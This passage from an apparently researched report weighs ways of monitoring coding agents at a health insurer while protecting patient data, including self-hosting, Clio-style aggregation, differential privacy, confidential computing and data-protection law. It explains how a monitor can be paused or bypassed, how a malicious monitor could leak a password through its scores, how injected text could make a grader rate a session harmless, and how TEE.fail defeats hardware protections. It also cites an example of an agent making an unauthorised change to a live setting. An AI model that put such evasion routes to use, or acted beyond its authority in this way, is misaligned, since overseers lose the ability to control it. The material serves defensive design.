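Some mistakes could expose the traces that self-hosting is meant to protect. If the insurer handles sign-in itself, its gateway labels each request with the user's identity and role, and Watcher relies on that label. The gateway must therefore remove any such label that a user has added. Otherwise, an employee could pose as an administrator and read everyone's sessions. Apollo's guide warns about this, but METR's exposed dashboard shows that skilled people sometimes overlook a broken login check.

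Apollo wrote the guide as instructions for an AI assistant, and it recommends giving the assistant access to the server so that it can run the commands itself. The guide includes precautions, such as telling the assistant not to print the file with the secret keys. Even so, the insurer might not want a coding agent to control the server that monitors its coding agents. The guide also allows an engineer to type the commands instead, which is slower but avoids the problem.

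Updates matter more for an agent monitor than for most internal software, because agents change quickly. According to Apollo Research's *Graders*, new releases of Watcher also update the monitors' instructions and models. Apollo updates its own cloud server, but self-hosted customers have to install each release themselves. If they skip versions, Apollo tells them to complete the required steps for each one, oldest first. LangWatch's *Upgrade Guide*, for another tool that customers can host themselves, tells them to check for breaking changes, back up their databases and try the new version on a test system first.

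An update can also introduce a new model provider. When Apollo replaced Google's models with OpenAI's in its recommended configuration, an insurer hosting the monitor itself would have needed an OpenAI account to adopt the change, and probably a review by its privacy team. Until that was finished, it would have had to stay on the old configuration or use models Apollo no longer recommended.

Delayed updates can also leave security holes open, as with the LangSmith flaw that self-hosting customers had to patch themselves. But an insurer that controls its updates can test a new release before relying on it, and wouldn't automatically receive a faulty one.

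### What the vendor no longer learns

A vendor that hosts many companies' traces may see a new kind of failure at one company and adjust the monitor for all of them. Apollo Research plans to identify Watcher's misses and false alarms automatically and use them to improve the monitor. A self-hosted installation sends Apollo no data for this. The insurer would still receive improvements based on other customers' experience, but its own near-misses wouldn't help anyone else unless it chose to report them.

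The size of this loss is unclear. Apollo developed its current defaults with sessions from its own staff, a separate dataset of coding sessions, and failures it planted in both. It has not published a comparison showing how much customers' traces would add. An insurer could also contribute without sharing everything, for example by describing a missed failure or recreating it with invented patients.

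When something breaks, Apollo's staff can't inspect the server directly, but the customer can send them a package of technical logs and settings that leaves out session content. Apollo warns that its automatic redaction may miss some secrets in this package, and asks customers to check every file before sharing it. An insurer that skipped this check could send Apollo a working password.

### Administrators who can switch the monitor off

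An administrator can set Watcher to "paused", which stops both the grading and the fixed rules, so that Watcher only records what the agent does. An engineer's own settings can't change this mode, but Apollo Research notes that editing the administrator's settings file on a machine changes it there. If Watcher distributes the organisation's settings, it overwrites such an edit within minutes. If the organisation allows it, engineers with Apple computers can also suspend grading from a menu for one, four or eight hours after entering a reason. When Watcher is set to enforce its decisions, engineers can't get around grading by quitting the program, because Watcher then denies any call that needs grading.

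Customers can pause the monitor in both the hosted and self-hosted versions, but Apollo runs the hosted server and could in principle notice that a customer's grading had stopped. It gets no such signal from a self-hosted installation. The insurer's server administrators can also edit the database and the access log directly, so someone who wanted to hide a harmful session might be able to delete both the session and the evidence of its removal.

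The insurer can make this harder by loading Watcher's settings from a file that the dashboard can't change, which self-hosted customers can do. Apollo Research suggests this for organisations that don't want any single administrator to be able to alter the settings. The file could, for example, be kept in a code repository where a colleague has to review each change. This protects the rules and the enforcement mode but not the stored sessions, so the insurer would need a second copy of the sessions under a different team's control.

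An internal auditor could also test the monitor from the engineer's side by running a harmless command that one of the rules should block. If the command went through, the auditor would know something was wrong without relying on the dashboard or the people who run it.

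## Can an outsider analyse traces without being able to read or keep them?

Self-hosting keeps the insurer's traces away from the monitor vendor, but then no outsider learns from those traces or checks what the insurer does with them. Researchers have developed several ways to answer an outsider's questions about traces without handing them over. The data holder can run the outsider's questions and return only totals. The outsider's program can run in hardware-protected memory designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it, which is called confidential computing. Cryptography can also be used to prove a fact about hidden data or to compute a result from data that stays encrypted.

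A security monitor must be able to flag one dangerous session soon enough for someone to act. Most of these methods can't do that.

| Method | What the outsider gets | Can it flag one dangerous session in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Totals from the data holder | Descriptions of groups of sessions, with the size of each group | No, because small groups are left out |
| Totals with differential privacy | The same, with random noise added | No, because the noise hides the effect of any one session |
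| Confidential computing | A verdict on each session, with signed evidence of which program produced it | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof that an agreed check gave a certain result | Only if the check is simple |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nothing readable; the data holder decrypts the result | Only if the check is simple |

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude but did not show the groups any conversations. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each group designed its own study, and Anthropic ran it on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot. METR studied Claude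 Code sessions to estimate how much time coding agents save.

Anthropic ran the studies with Clio, a tool it had built for its own staff and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
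2. Clio turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are similar.
3. It drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
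6. Clio sorts the groups into broader categories so that people can browse them.

Clio is cheap and fairly accurate. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. When they tested it on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, it recovered the topic categories with 94% accuracy.

If the insurer ran Clio on its agents' sessions, the first step might reduce the session in our example to "find out why claims were rejected and change a live setting". The third step would remove it unless many other sessions resembled it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

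Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse, but without the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. It can link these results to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff can see them. Anthropic used this method to find a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so a monitor that judged each one separately would probably have missed the network. But Anthropic could act against the accounts only because it had removed protections that it relies on when it shares results with outsiders.

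### What the researchers couldn't check

The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Clio's answers with the original text. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude conversations, which cover different subjects, and the researchers couldn't read those conversations to find out why. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused errors in Clio's answers.

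Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. A vendor that asked the insurer which rule its agent broke in each session could get a long list of trivial or imaginary violations. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use group sizes to measure how common a harm is.

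Anthropic's staff read every group's summary before sharing it, and edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. Besides the misleading Oxford results, they withheld descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. This is sensible for published data, but an outside safety evaluator might consider those groups the most important. Anthropic's contracts otherwise let the researchers publish unflattering findings.

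The pilot provides little evidence about companies like the insurer, because it excluded business customers. The Claude Code sessions came from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The pilot was also slow. The partnerships began in February and Anthropic published its account in August, when a dangerous session from April would already have been months old.

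### Extracting a secret from a summary

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available on request, to try to identify users from them. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the summary repeated distinctive wording from that project. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people used the project. The insurer might disagree if a summary revealed which confidential software it licensed.

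The Imperial team worked only with the finished results. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more active attacker in *CLIOPATRA*, one who plants conversations designed to make Clio reveal what someone else said. They built a local copy of Clio and mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease.

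When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the most successful version of the attack identified the disease for 39 of 100 targets. Guessing from the known facts alone was right for 22. An attacker who answered only when the summary named a disease was right every time, but answered for only 17 targets. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy that ran on Qwen models, for which Anthropic hadn't designed Clio's instructions. In a separate test, the attack recovered API keys from 56 of 100 invented coding requests, though those requests had told the model to reproduce the key unchanged.

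The attack became much less effective as the data grew. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it extracted the disease for 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. More worryingly, the attack produced 163 summaries that revealed a target's disease across all the models tested, and the model that does Clio's final privacy check rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them the highest privacy score, often because they didn't contain a name.

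Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes the sampling dates only after a study and the planted conversations would have to be picked at random from very heavy traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for a service as large as Claude.ai. It would be much weaker for an insurer that analysed all of its few thousand sessions, because any employee with a coding agent could plant some.

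The insurer could reduce the risk by replacing free-text summaries with fixed-choice answers to questions such as whether the agent changed a live setting. A yes-or-no answer can't contain a password. But totals can still reveal information about individual conversations. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by the user's level of frustration. If the published results show 70% low and 29% medium, anyone can work out that the user's frustration was high in the one conversation left out.

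### Differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding random noise, so that the published result would be nearly as likely without any particular conversation. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two sets of data x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E:

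Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of a result. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The other number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

Suppose the insurer counts the sessions that included an unauthorised change to a live setting, adds noise with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and reports the result to its vendor. The reported number will be 1 about 46% of the time if there was one such session, and about 17% of the time if there were none. The first probability is 2.718 times the second, the most the formula allows. A vendor that sees a 1 therefore can't be confident that any such session took place.

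That protects privacy, but it makes a reliable alarm impossible. If an alarm with ε = 1 goes off 5% of the time when the data contains no dangerous session, adding one can raise the rate to at most 13.6%. The insurer could choose a larger ε to make the alarm more sensitive, but the alarm would then reveal more about that session.

Liu and colleagues at Google applied the method to a simplified version of Clio. Their system, URANIA, groups conversations with a differentially private procedure, adds noise to the group sizes, and drops groups that are then too small. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. URANIA adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's summary from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations.

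The team tested URANIA on public chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by the ordinary version it still found. Each step that uses the conversations adds to the total ε:

| Setting | Total ε | Topics still found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

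Even the "high privacy" setting gives a fairly weak guarantee. With ε = 5, including one conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely. In the worst case, someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular conversation was in the data could become 60% sure of it, but a real attacker would usually learn less.

The summaries that remained weren't necessarily worse. A language model acting as judge preferred URANIA's summaries to the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because they were more focused. But it rated both kinds below 1.4 out of 5 on average, so its preference is weak evidence that URANIA's summaries were good. A model that sees only keywords may also invent details. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) includes a comparison system modelled on URANIA, whose instructions tell the model not to invent names,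 dates or examples.

Differential privacy helped against planted conversations. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of URANIA that ran on Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct at ε = 25, down from 100%. They note that such a high ε would normally offer too little protection, but it still worked much better than Clio's privacy check.

Liu and colleagues point out two limits that matter for the insurer. URANIA protects each conversation separately, so a patient who appears in thirty sessions gets a much weaker guarantee than one who appears once. The guarantee also covers only the published summaries, and whoever runs the analysis still has all the original text. The method therefore suits an insurer that analyses its own sessions and shares the results, but it would not protect sessions already sent to the vendor.

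### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing lets a program read the whole trace while hiding it from the people who run the machine. The insurer first needs evidence that the right program is running in protected memory, which remote attestation provides through a hardware-signed statement about the program.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe a system called Omega that runs AI agents this way on AMD processors and Nvidia H100 graphics chips. They designed it for agents, but a vendor could run a monitor in the same order:

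1. **Measure the program.** Before the program starts, the processor computes a hash of its first component, which changes if anyone alters the code. That component then measures the software that loads after it. The graphics chip produces a report of its own.
2. **Sign the measurement.** The processor signs a report containing the measurement. The report also covers a random number that the insurer has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as new, and a public key created inside the protected memory.
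3. **Check it.** The insurer verifies the signature and compares the measurements with those of the version it approved.
4. **Release the key.** The insurer and the program agree on an encryption key that the machine's operator doesn't have.
5. **Process the trace.** The insurer sends the encrypted trace. The program decrypts it in protected memory and runs the grading model on the protected graphics chip.
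6. **Return only the verdict.** The program sends back a score or an alarm and deletes the trace.

In the insurer's case, the monitor could read the engineer's request, the claims log and the password, and return "unauthorised change, 7 out of 10". It would have as much information as an ordinary vendor-hosted monitor, so the insurer wouldn't have to weaken the monitor to protect its patients.

The hardware is also fast enough to block commands. In tests by Bodea and colleagues, checks took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent's own software, but the system can reuse much of this work. Measuring each request and its answer added about 0.2 seconds. An agent took 7% longer per step than on ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than in containers, which are a lighter way to separate programs. The graphics chip's protected mode slowed the model's text output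 by less than 3%.

These figures come from one server and a small model with 8 billion parameters, so a large grading model could behave differently. The prototype also lacked part of the planned isolation between agents. Bodea's team estimated that including it would add almost no time, but didn't test the complete system.

Omega can do some monitoring itself. It checks each tool call against written rules before allowing it, and a rule can, for example, limit which addresses an agent may email. It also keeps a log that reveals later changes to its entries, and an outsider can verify that the log came from a genuine copy of Omega. At the insurer, this would make it harder for a server administrator to delete a harmful session unnoticed.

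Large companies already use similar systems for consumer AI. Apple has processed some requests from its devices through Private Cloud Compute since 2024, and Meta uses confidential computing for some AI features in WhatsApp. Both systems protect people's requests to an assistant rather than letting a third party monitor agents. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using this kind of hardware to let an auditor run safety tests without seeing the developer's model, and to let the public verify which tests produced the result. According to the paper, everyone involved would still depend on the hardware's makers.

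### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail that defeats this protection on recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the attacker can then match encrypted values to the originals if the data has few possible values. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, and says it takes at most three minutes.

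TEE.fail works on DDR5, the current type of memory, while two attacks published shortly before it, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. They also showed how someone with such a key could run AI software unprotected on Nvidia chips that are supposed to protect it.

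A stolen key is especially damaging because the operator can use it to sign false reports. The insurer would find a valid signature and send its traces to a machine whose operator could read them. Keysight (2025), discussing the earlier attacks on an older Intel system, notes that a customer can't tell whether a stolen key signed the report. One compromised machine could therefore undermine trust in all the others.

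Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks, as SecurityWeek reports. Omega's threat model also excludes such attacks. This is reasonable if the threat is a hacker on the internet, but a vendor that runs the monitor in its own server room has the physical access to carry them out. The insurer would be safer if the monitor ran at a large cloud company that guards its buildings and has no use for the traces. The insurer would then have to trust the cloud company's staff and physical security, although confidential computing is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

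### What attestation doesn't prove

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. If the approved version of the monitor copied every password into an error report, the hardware would still confirm that it was the approved version. The insurer would have to inspect the code, or rely on someone who had, and confirm that the code produces the measured program. Every update changes the measurement, so the insurer would have to repeat these checks for each release.

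Even a short verdict can leak data. A score from 1 to 10 carries very little information, but a malicious monitor could encode a random 16-character password in about 29 scores. A written explanation could contain the whole password. The insurer can avoid both risks by having the program encrypt its verdicts so that only the insurer can read them. The vendor would then learn nothing from the session, and the insurer's own staff would have to investigate every alarm.

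The grading model can also make mistakes when it runs inside protected memory. A document the agent opened might contain text written to make the grading model rate the session as harmless. Attestation would still succeed because the program would be unchanged.

An attested monitor can also be given an incomplete trace. This matters most when an AI developer is under outside review, because a signed verdict would cover only the sessions the developer chose to submit. Embedded evaluators can at least ask staff what is missing.

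### Zero-knowledge proofs and homomorphic encryption

Cryptography could remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The insurer would publish a hash of each trace, which commits the insurer to that version without revealing the contents. It would then run an agreed check on its own systems and send the vendor or an auditor a proof that it had used the committed trace and reported the result correctly. The insurer couldn't alter the trace afterwards or run a more lenient check without being detected.

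This would work best for simple rules, such as whether any outgoing request contained one of the insurer's current passwords. For a language model, the proof has to cover the billions of calculations behind each answer, and producing it takes far more computation than running the model. The proof also shows only that the insurer ran the agreed model correctly, so it would still be valid if the model misjudged the change to the live setting and gave the wrong verdict.

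Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. The insurer would encrypt the trace and send it to the vendor, whose monitor would produce an encrypted score without decrypting the trace. Only the insurer could read the score. Unlike confidential computing, this would protect the trace even if the vendor took the machine apart.

It is also extremely slow for language models, which matters because an agent has to wait while a blocking monitor decides. If a normal check takes two seconds, one that is a thousand times slower takes more than half an hour. Encryption also interferes with the staged grading that keeps a monitor like Watcher affordable, because a vendor that can't read the first model's score doesn't know which calls to pass to the stronger one. It would have to run both models on every call, or wait for the insurer to decrypt each score and reply.

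Both techniques are more practical for checks after the fact. An auditor could ask the insurer to prove overnight that it had applied a fixed rule to every session it had committed to that day. That wouldn't stop the agent from changing the live setting, but it would make it much harder for the insurer to claim falsely that it had run a check.

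## What do the law and suppliers' contracts permit and require?

The insurer handles patients' data, so data protection law applies whichever arrangement it chooses. We assume it is a private health insurer in Germany and therefore subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### Who answers for the patients' data

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is another company that the processor brings in. The insurer is the controller in every arrangement below, but the other companies' roles change.

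| Arrangement | Monitor vendor | Grading model's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted, with the vendor's model account | Processor | Sub-processor |
| Vendor-hosted, with the insurer's model account | Processor | Processor |
| Self-hosted, with commercial grading models | No role, unless it receives personal data, for example in a support file | Processor |
| Self-hosted, with the insurer's own models | No role, with the same exception | No role |

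These roles depend on what a company does, whatever the contract calls it. Under Article 28(10), a processor that chooses its own purpose for the data becomes a controller for that use. A vendor that trained its next monitor on the insurer's traces would probably become a controller. It would then need its own legal grounds for using patients' health data, and these would be hard to find.

With self-hosting, the vendor no longer handles the data, but the insurer keeps all its own duties. It must still have a legal basis for the monitoring, tell people about it, secure the data, answer patients who ask for a copy, and delete what it no longer needs. It also takes over work that a vendor might otherwise do, such as finding one patient's details in old grades and backups.

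The GDPR covers only information about people. The software licence and trade-secret law protect the supplier's source code in the same trace.

### What a processing agreement must contain

Article 28 requires a written contract between the insurer and each processor. The contract must describe the data, the people it concerns, and the purpose and length of the processing. It must also commit the processor to:

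- follow the insurer's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad;
- keep the data secure and bind its staff to confidentiality;
- use sub-processors only with the insurer's permission, and hold them to the same duties;
- help the insurer answer patients' requests, report breaches and assess risks;
- delete or return the data at the end;
- show that it complies, and allow audits.

The insurer can approve sub-processors one by one or give general permission. With general permission, a vendor that wanted to switch its hosted monitor from Google's models to OpenAI's would have to tell the insurer first, so that it could object. If the new provider mishandled the data, the vendor would remain liable to the insurer.

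Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that businesses find adding another data vendor a lot of work, partly because they have to notify their own customers and update contracts. One monitor can add several vendors, and each may have its own sub-processors. For example, OpenAI uses Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its European address.

A private German health insurer also needs a secrecy clause. Section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime for the insurer's staff to reveal patients' secrets without authority. Staff may share these secrets with an outside service as far as its work requires, but the insurer must make sure the service is bound to secrecy.

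The contract should also set a deadline, such as 24 hours, for the vendor to report break-ins to the insurer. The GDPR gives the insurer 72 hours to notify the authorities after it learns of a reportable breach, but only requires the vendor to inform the insurer "without undue delay". After the Mixpanel break-in, OpenAI waited 16 days for its affected data.

### How much the insurer may send

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Adequacy matters as well as necessity, because if the insurer masked so much that the monitor couldn't recognise an unauthorised change, it would be sharing the remaining data for little benefit.

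Health data has stricter rules. Article 9 bans its use unless a specific exception applies, and a company's general interest in security isn't one. The insurer would have to show that monitoring falls within the exception it already relies on to handle claims, or leave the health data out. This is probably the weakest point in the legal case for sending whole traces, and a good reason to withhold tool results, which contain nearly all the patients' details.

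The insurer would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 requires for large-scale use of health data. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. A comparison of the monitor's catch rates on masked and unmasked traces would be good evidence of necessity. If a high risk remained, the insurer would have to consult the data protection authority before starting.

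Placeholders may reduce the vendor's duties. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. A vendor that received "patient 12" without the insurer's list might therefore hold no personal data about that patient. But a rare treatment and a date could identify someone, and the trace would usually still name the engineer. The court also assessed the duty to tell people who receives their data from the position of the organisation that collected it, so using placeholders wouldn't excuse the insurer from telling patients about the vendor.

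Sending data outside Europe requires a further legal ground. The insurer can rely on a European Commission decision that a country protects data adequately, or use the Commission's standard contract clauses and check the other country's law. American companies can join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission accepts as adequate. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. An insurer that relied on the framework alone would need another ground if a court struck it down.

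Storing traces in Europe helps, although access by support staff in the US can still count as a transfer. Providers' regional options also have limits:

- OpenAI can store and process prompts in Europe for approved customers. It charges 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026, and may keep account and usage data elsewhere.
- Microsoft stores data in the region the customer chooses, but in its "Global" deployments it may process prompts outside that region.

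### When the law requires a log

By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to keep records of what their AI systems do. Its main logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The company that develops the system | Build in automatic logs of events that help people spot risks and monitor the system |
| 19 | The same company | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
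| 26 | The organisation that uses the system | Monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The insurer's coding agent probably isn't high-risk, because it only investigates a software fault. An agent that set people's health insurance prices would be high-risk. Jenkins and colleagues warn, though, that the Act's roles don't clearly fit agents built from different companies' parts.

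If the insurer used such a pricing agent, the AI Act would require it to keep the log for at least six months, and the GDPR would forbid it to keep personal data longer than necessary. The six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR lets an organisation refuse a deletion request if another law obliges it to keep the data.

Deciding what to log is harder than deciding how long to keep the log. Article 12 requires a record of relevant events but not a copy of every prompt and file. The insurer could keep the time, the agent's version, the tool calls and the decision for six months, and delete the medical details sooner. But if a patient later claimed that the agent had misread her records, the insurer might need those details to check the claim.

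The French data protection authority, CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations normally keep ordinary system logs for six months to a year, which fits the AI Act's minimum. Jenkins and colleagues propose judging layered audit trails and similar designs by whether regulators, courts and affected people can get answers to the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

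### What the insurer owes its engineers

The GDPR also protects the engineer, so the insurer must explain what the monitor records, why, for how long, and who receives it. Engineers who read only a general notice that "we monitor IT systems" would hardly know that the monitor stores their questions and their decisions to approve or refuse a command.

In Germany, the insurer may also need an agreement with its works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it for that, so it covers an agent monitor that stores sessions under engineers' names. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

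In 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what the employees did there. That reason would not have applied if the employer had added a monitor that recorded every session.

An agreement with the works council could stop managers from searching sessions by name, limit access to security staff, and require deletion after 90 days. It couldn't lower the GDPR's standards, as the Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024.

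The AI Act adds limits on how an employer uses the records. If the insurer used its monitor to evaluate engineers' performance, the monitor could become a high-risk system, and the insurer would have to inform the engineers and their representatives before using it. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. European Commission guidelines published that month limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as voice or typing rhythm. A tool that picks out frustrated-sounding messages, as Paxel does, probably falls outside the ban if it reads only text, but the GDPR and the works council's rights would still apply.

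### What model providers store

Many buyers treat zero data retention as the solution to all this. Without it, providers usually keep some content for a while to look for misuse:

- OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days.
- Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for its API, the service through which other software uses its models. If its safety system flags a conversation, Anthropic can keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven.
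- Google may store suspicious prompts to its own models for up to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, a separate type of contract, are exempt by default.
- Microsoft kept prompts to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days, according to a February 2025 answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), but stored none for customers it had approved for modified monitoring.

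A monitor may trigger these safety systems unusually often, because it sends commands that already look suspicious. If the insurer's agent tried to break into another company, the monitor's request for a judgement could look like part of the attack. The provider might then keep the excerpt in that request longer than the rest of the session.

| Provider | When its staff may read prompts | Zero data retention for the most capable models |
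|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not under zero data retention, except for suspected child abuse images. Where OpenAI withdraws that option to investigate severe risks, staff may read flagged content | Available with approval, but OpenAI can exclude a model for a particular customer after written notice |
| Anthropic | After a safety flag, for example, and only by a small group of approved reviewers | Not normally, though some customers have a temporary exception |
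| Google | If flagged, for customers on its standard online terms and for outside companies' "Advanced AI" models | For outside companies' models, only if the model's developer offers it and approves |
| Microsoft | If flagged, under its 2024 terms for OpenAI's models | Claude's most capable models require a subscription with retention switched on |

Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, wherever customers use them. The list of these models includes every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos since June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that the company logs each time a reviewer opens retained data, and that the reviewer can't alter the log.

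Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* said that reviewers for European deployments were in Europe. But the company that sells access to a model isn't always the one that handles the data. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Anthropic is the data processor for Claude on Microsoft's Foundry platform and runs the models on infrastructure it manages.

The terms for the same model can also depend on who sells it. If the insurer bought GPT-6 Luna, Watcher's default first grader, from OpenAI with zero data retention, OpenAI wouldn't store the prompts. On Google Cloud, Luna counts as "Advanced AI", so Google would log every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the insurer got an exemption. An insurer could therefore lose zero data retention by moving its grading to another cloud.

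Zero data retention still allows some storage. OpenAI may keep encrypted data derived from a prompt on its graphics chips for up to 24 hours so that it can answer similar requests faster. Some of its services, including one for running agents, store content until the customer deletes it, even if zero data retention is on. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists similar exceptions. If the insurer's agent used Google Search to ground its answers, Google would store the search queries and related context for up to three days, and the insurer couldn't turn this off.

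### A provider that stores nothing can't investigate later

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work, or spread a spying campaign over several accounts. If the provider deletes each prompt immediately, it can't compare that prompt with later ones. Stored data can also help customers, for example when unusual activity reveals that someone has stolen their login.

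Anthropic accepts in a risk report that the rule could hurt its business, but calls it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

OpenAI agreed about the problem but kept zero data retention. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, previewed Private Safety Processing, in which an automated system looks for patterns across requests stored on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem. The customer can investigate an alert and decide whether to share the evidence. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the requests on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys only the customer holds.

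Anthropic soon took a similar step. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company was introducing safeguards meant to match the protection of zero data retention. The system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and sends alerts to their staff. In late November, Anthropic said the system was still rolling out in phases. Meanwhile, the company was letting some customers use its Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications.

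These designs keep evidence for a later investigation without giving the provider's staff access. But the customer holds the evidence, so an intruder who controls the insurer's cloud account might be able to delete both the traces and the provider's safety data. Misuse by the customer is also a problem, because a provider that knows only an alert's type and severity may struggle to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Microsoft has warned that its detection may be less accurate when no person reviews the flagged content.

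### When the patients are American

If the insurer were American, its main health privacy law would be the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles identifiable patient data for an insurer is a "business associate", and the insurer must sign a business associate agreement with it before sharing the data. The agreement limits how the vendor may use the data and requires it to protect the data, report breaches and, where possible, return or destroy the data when the agreement ends. The vendor needs a similar agreement with its model provider. If the insurer hosts the monitor itself, it signs an agreement with the model provider directly.

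An agreement is needed even when the data is encrypted, because the US health department's guidance treats a cloud company that stores patients' data as a business associate even if the company has no key to read it. Data can also remain covered by HIPAA after names are removed. The standard method for de-identifying data requires an organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including most dates more specific than a year, and the insurer's claims log would be full of treatment dates.

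The model provider's agreement may cover only some of its products. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* includes its API only with modified retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists what is possible with Claude:

| How the insurer uses Claude | Does the agreement cover it? | Can it use the most capable models? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, with the HIPAA configuration | Yes | Yes |
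| Claude Code with zero data retention | Yes | No |
| Claude Code with standard retention, without the HIPAA configuration | No | Yes |
| The HIPAA-ready API | Yes | Yes |
| The regular API with zero data retention | Yes | No |
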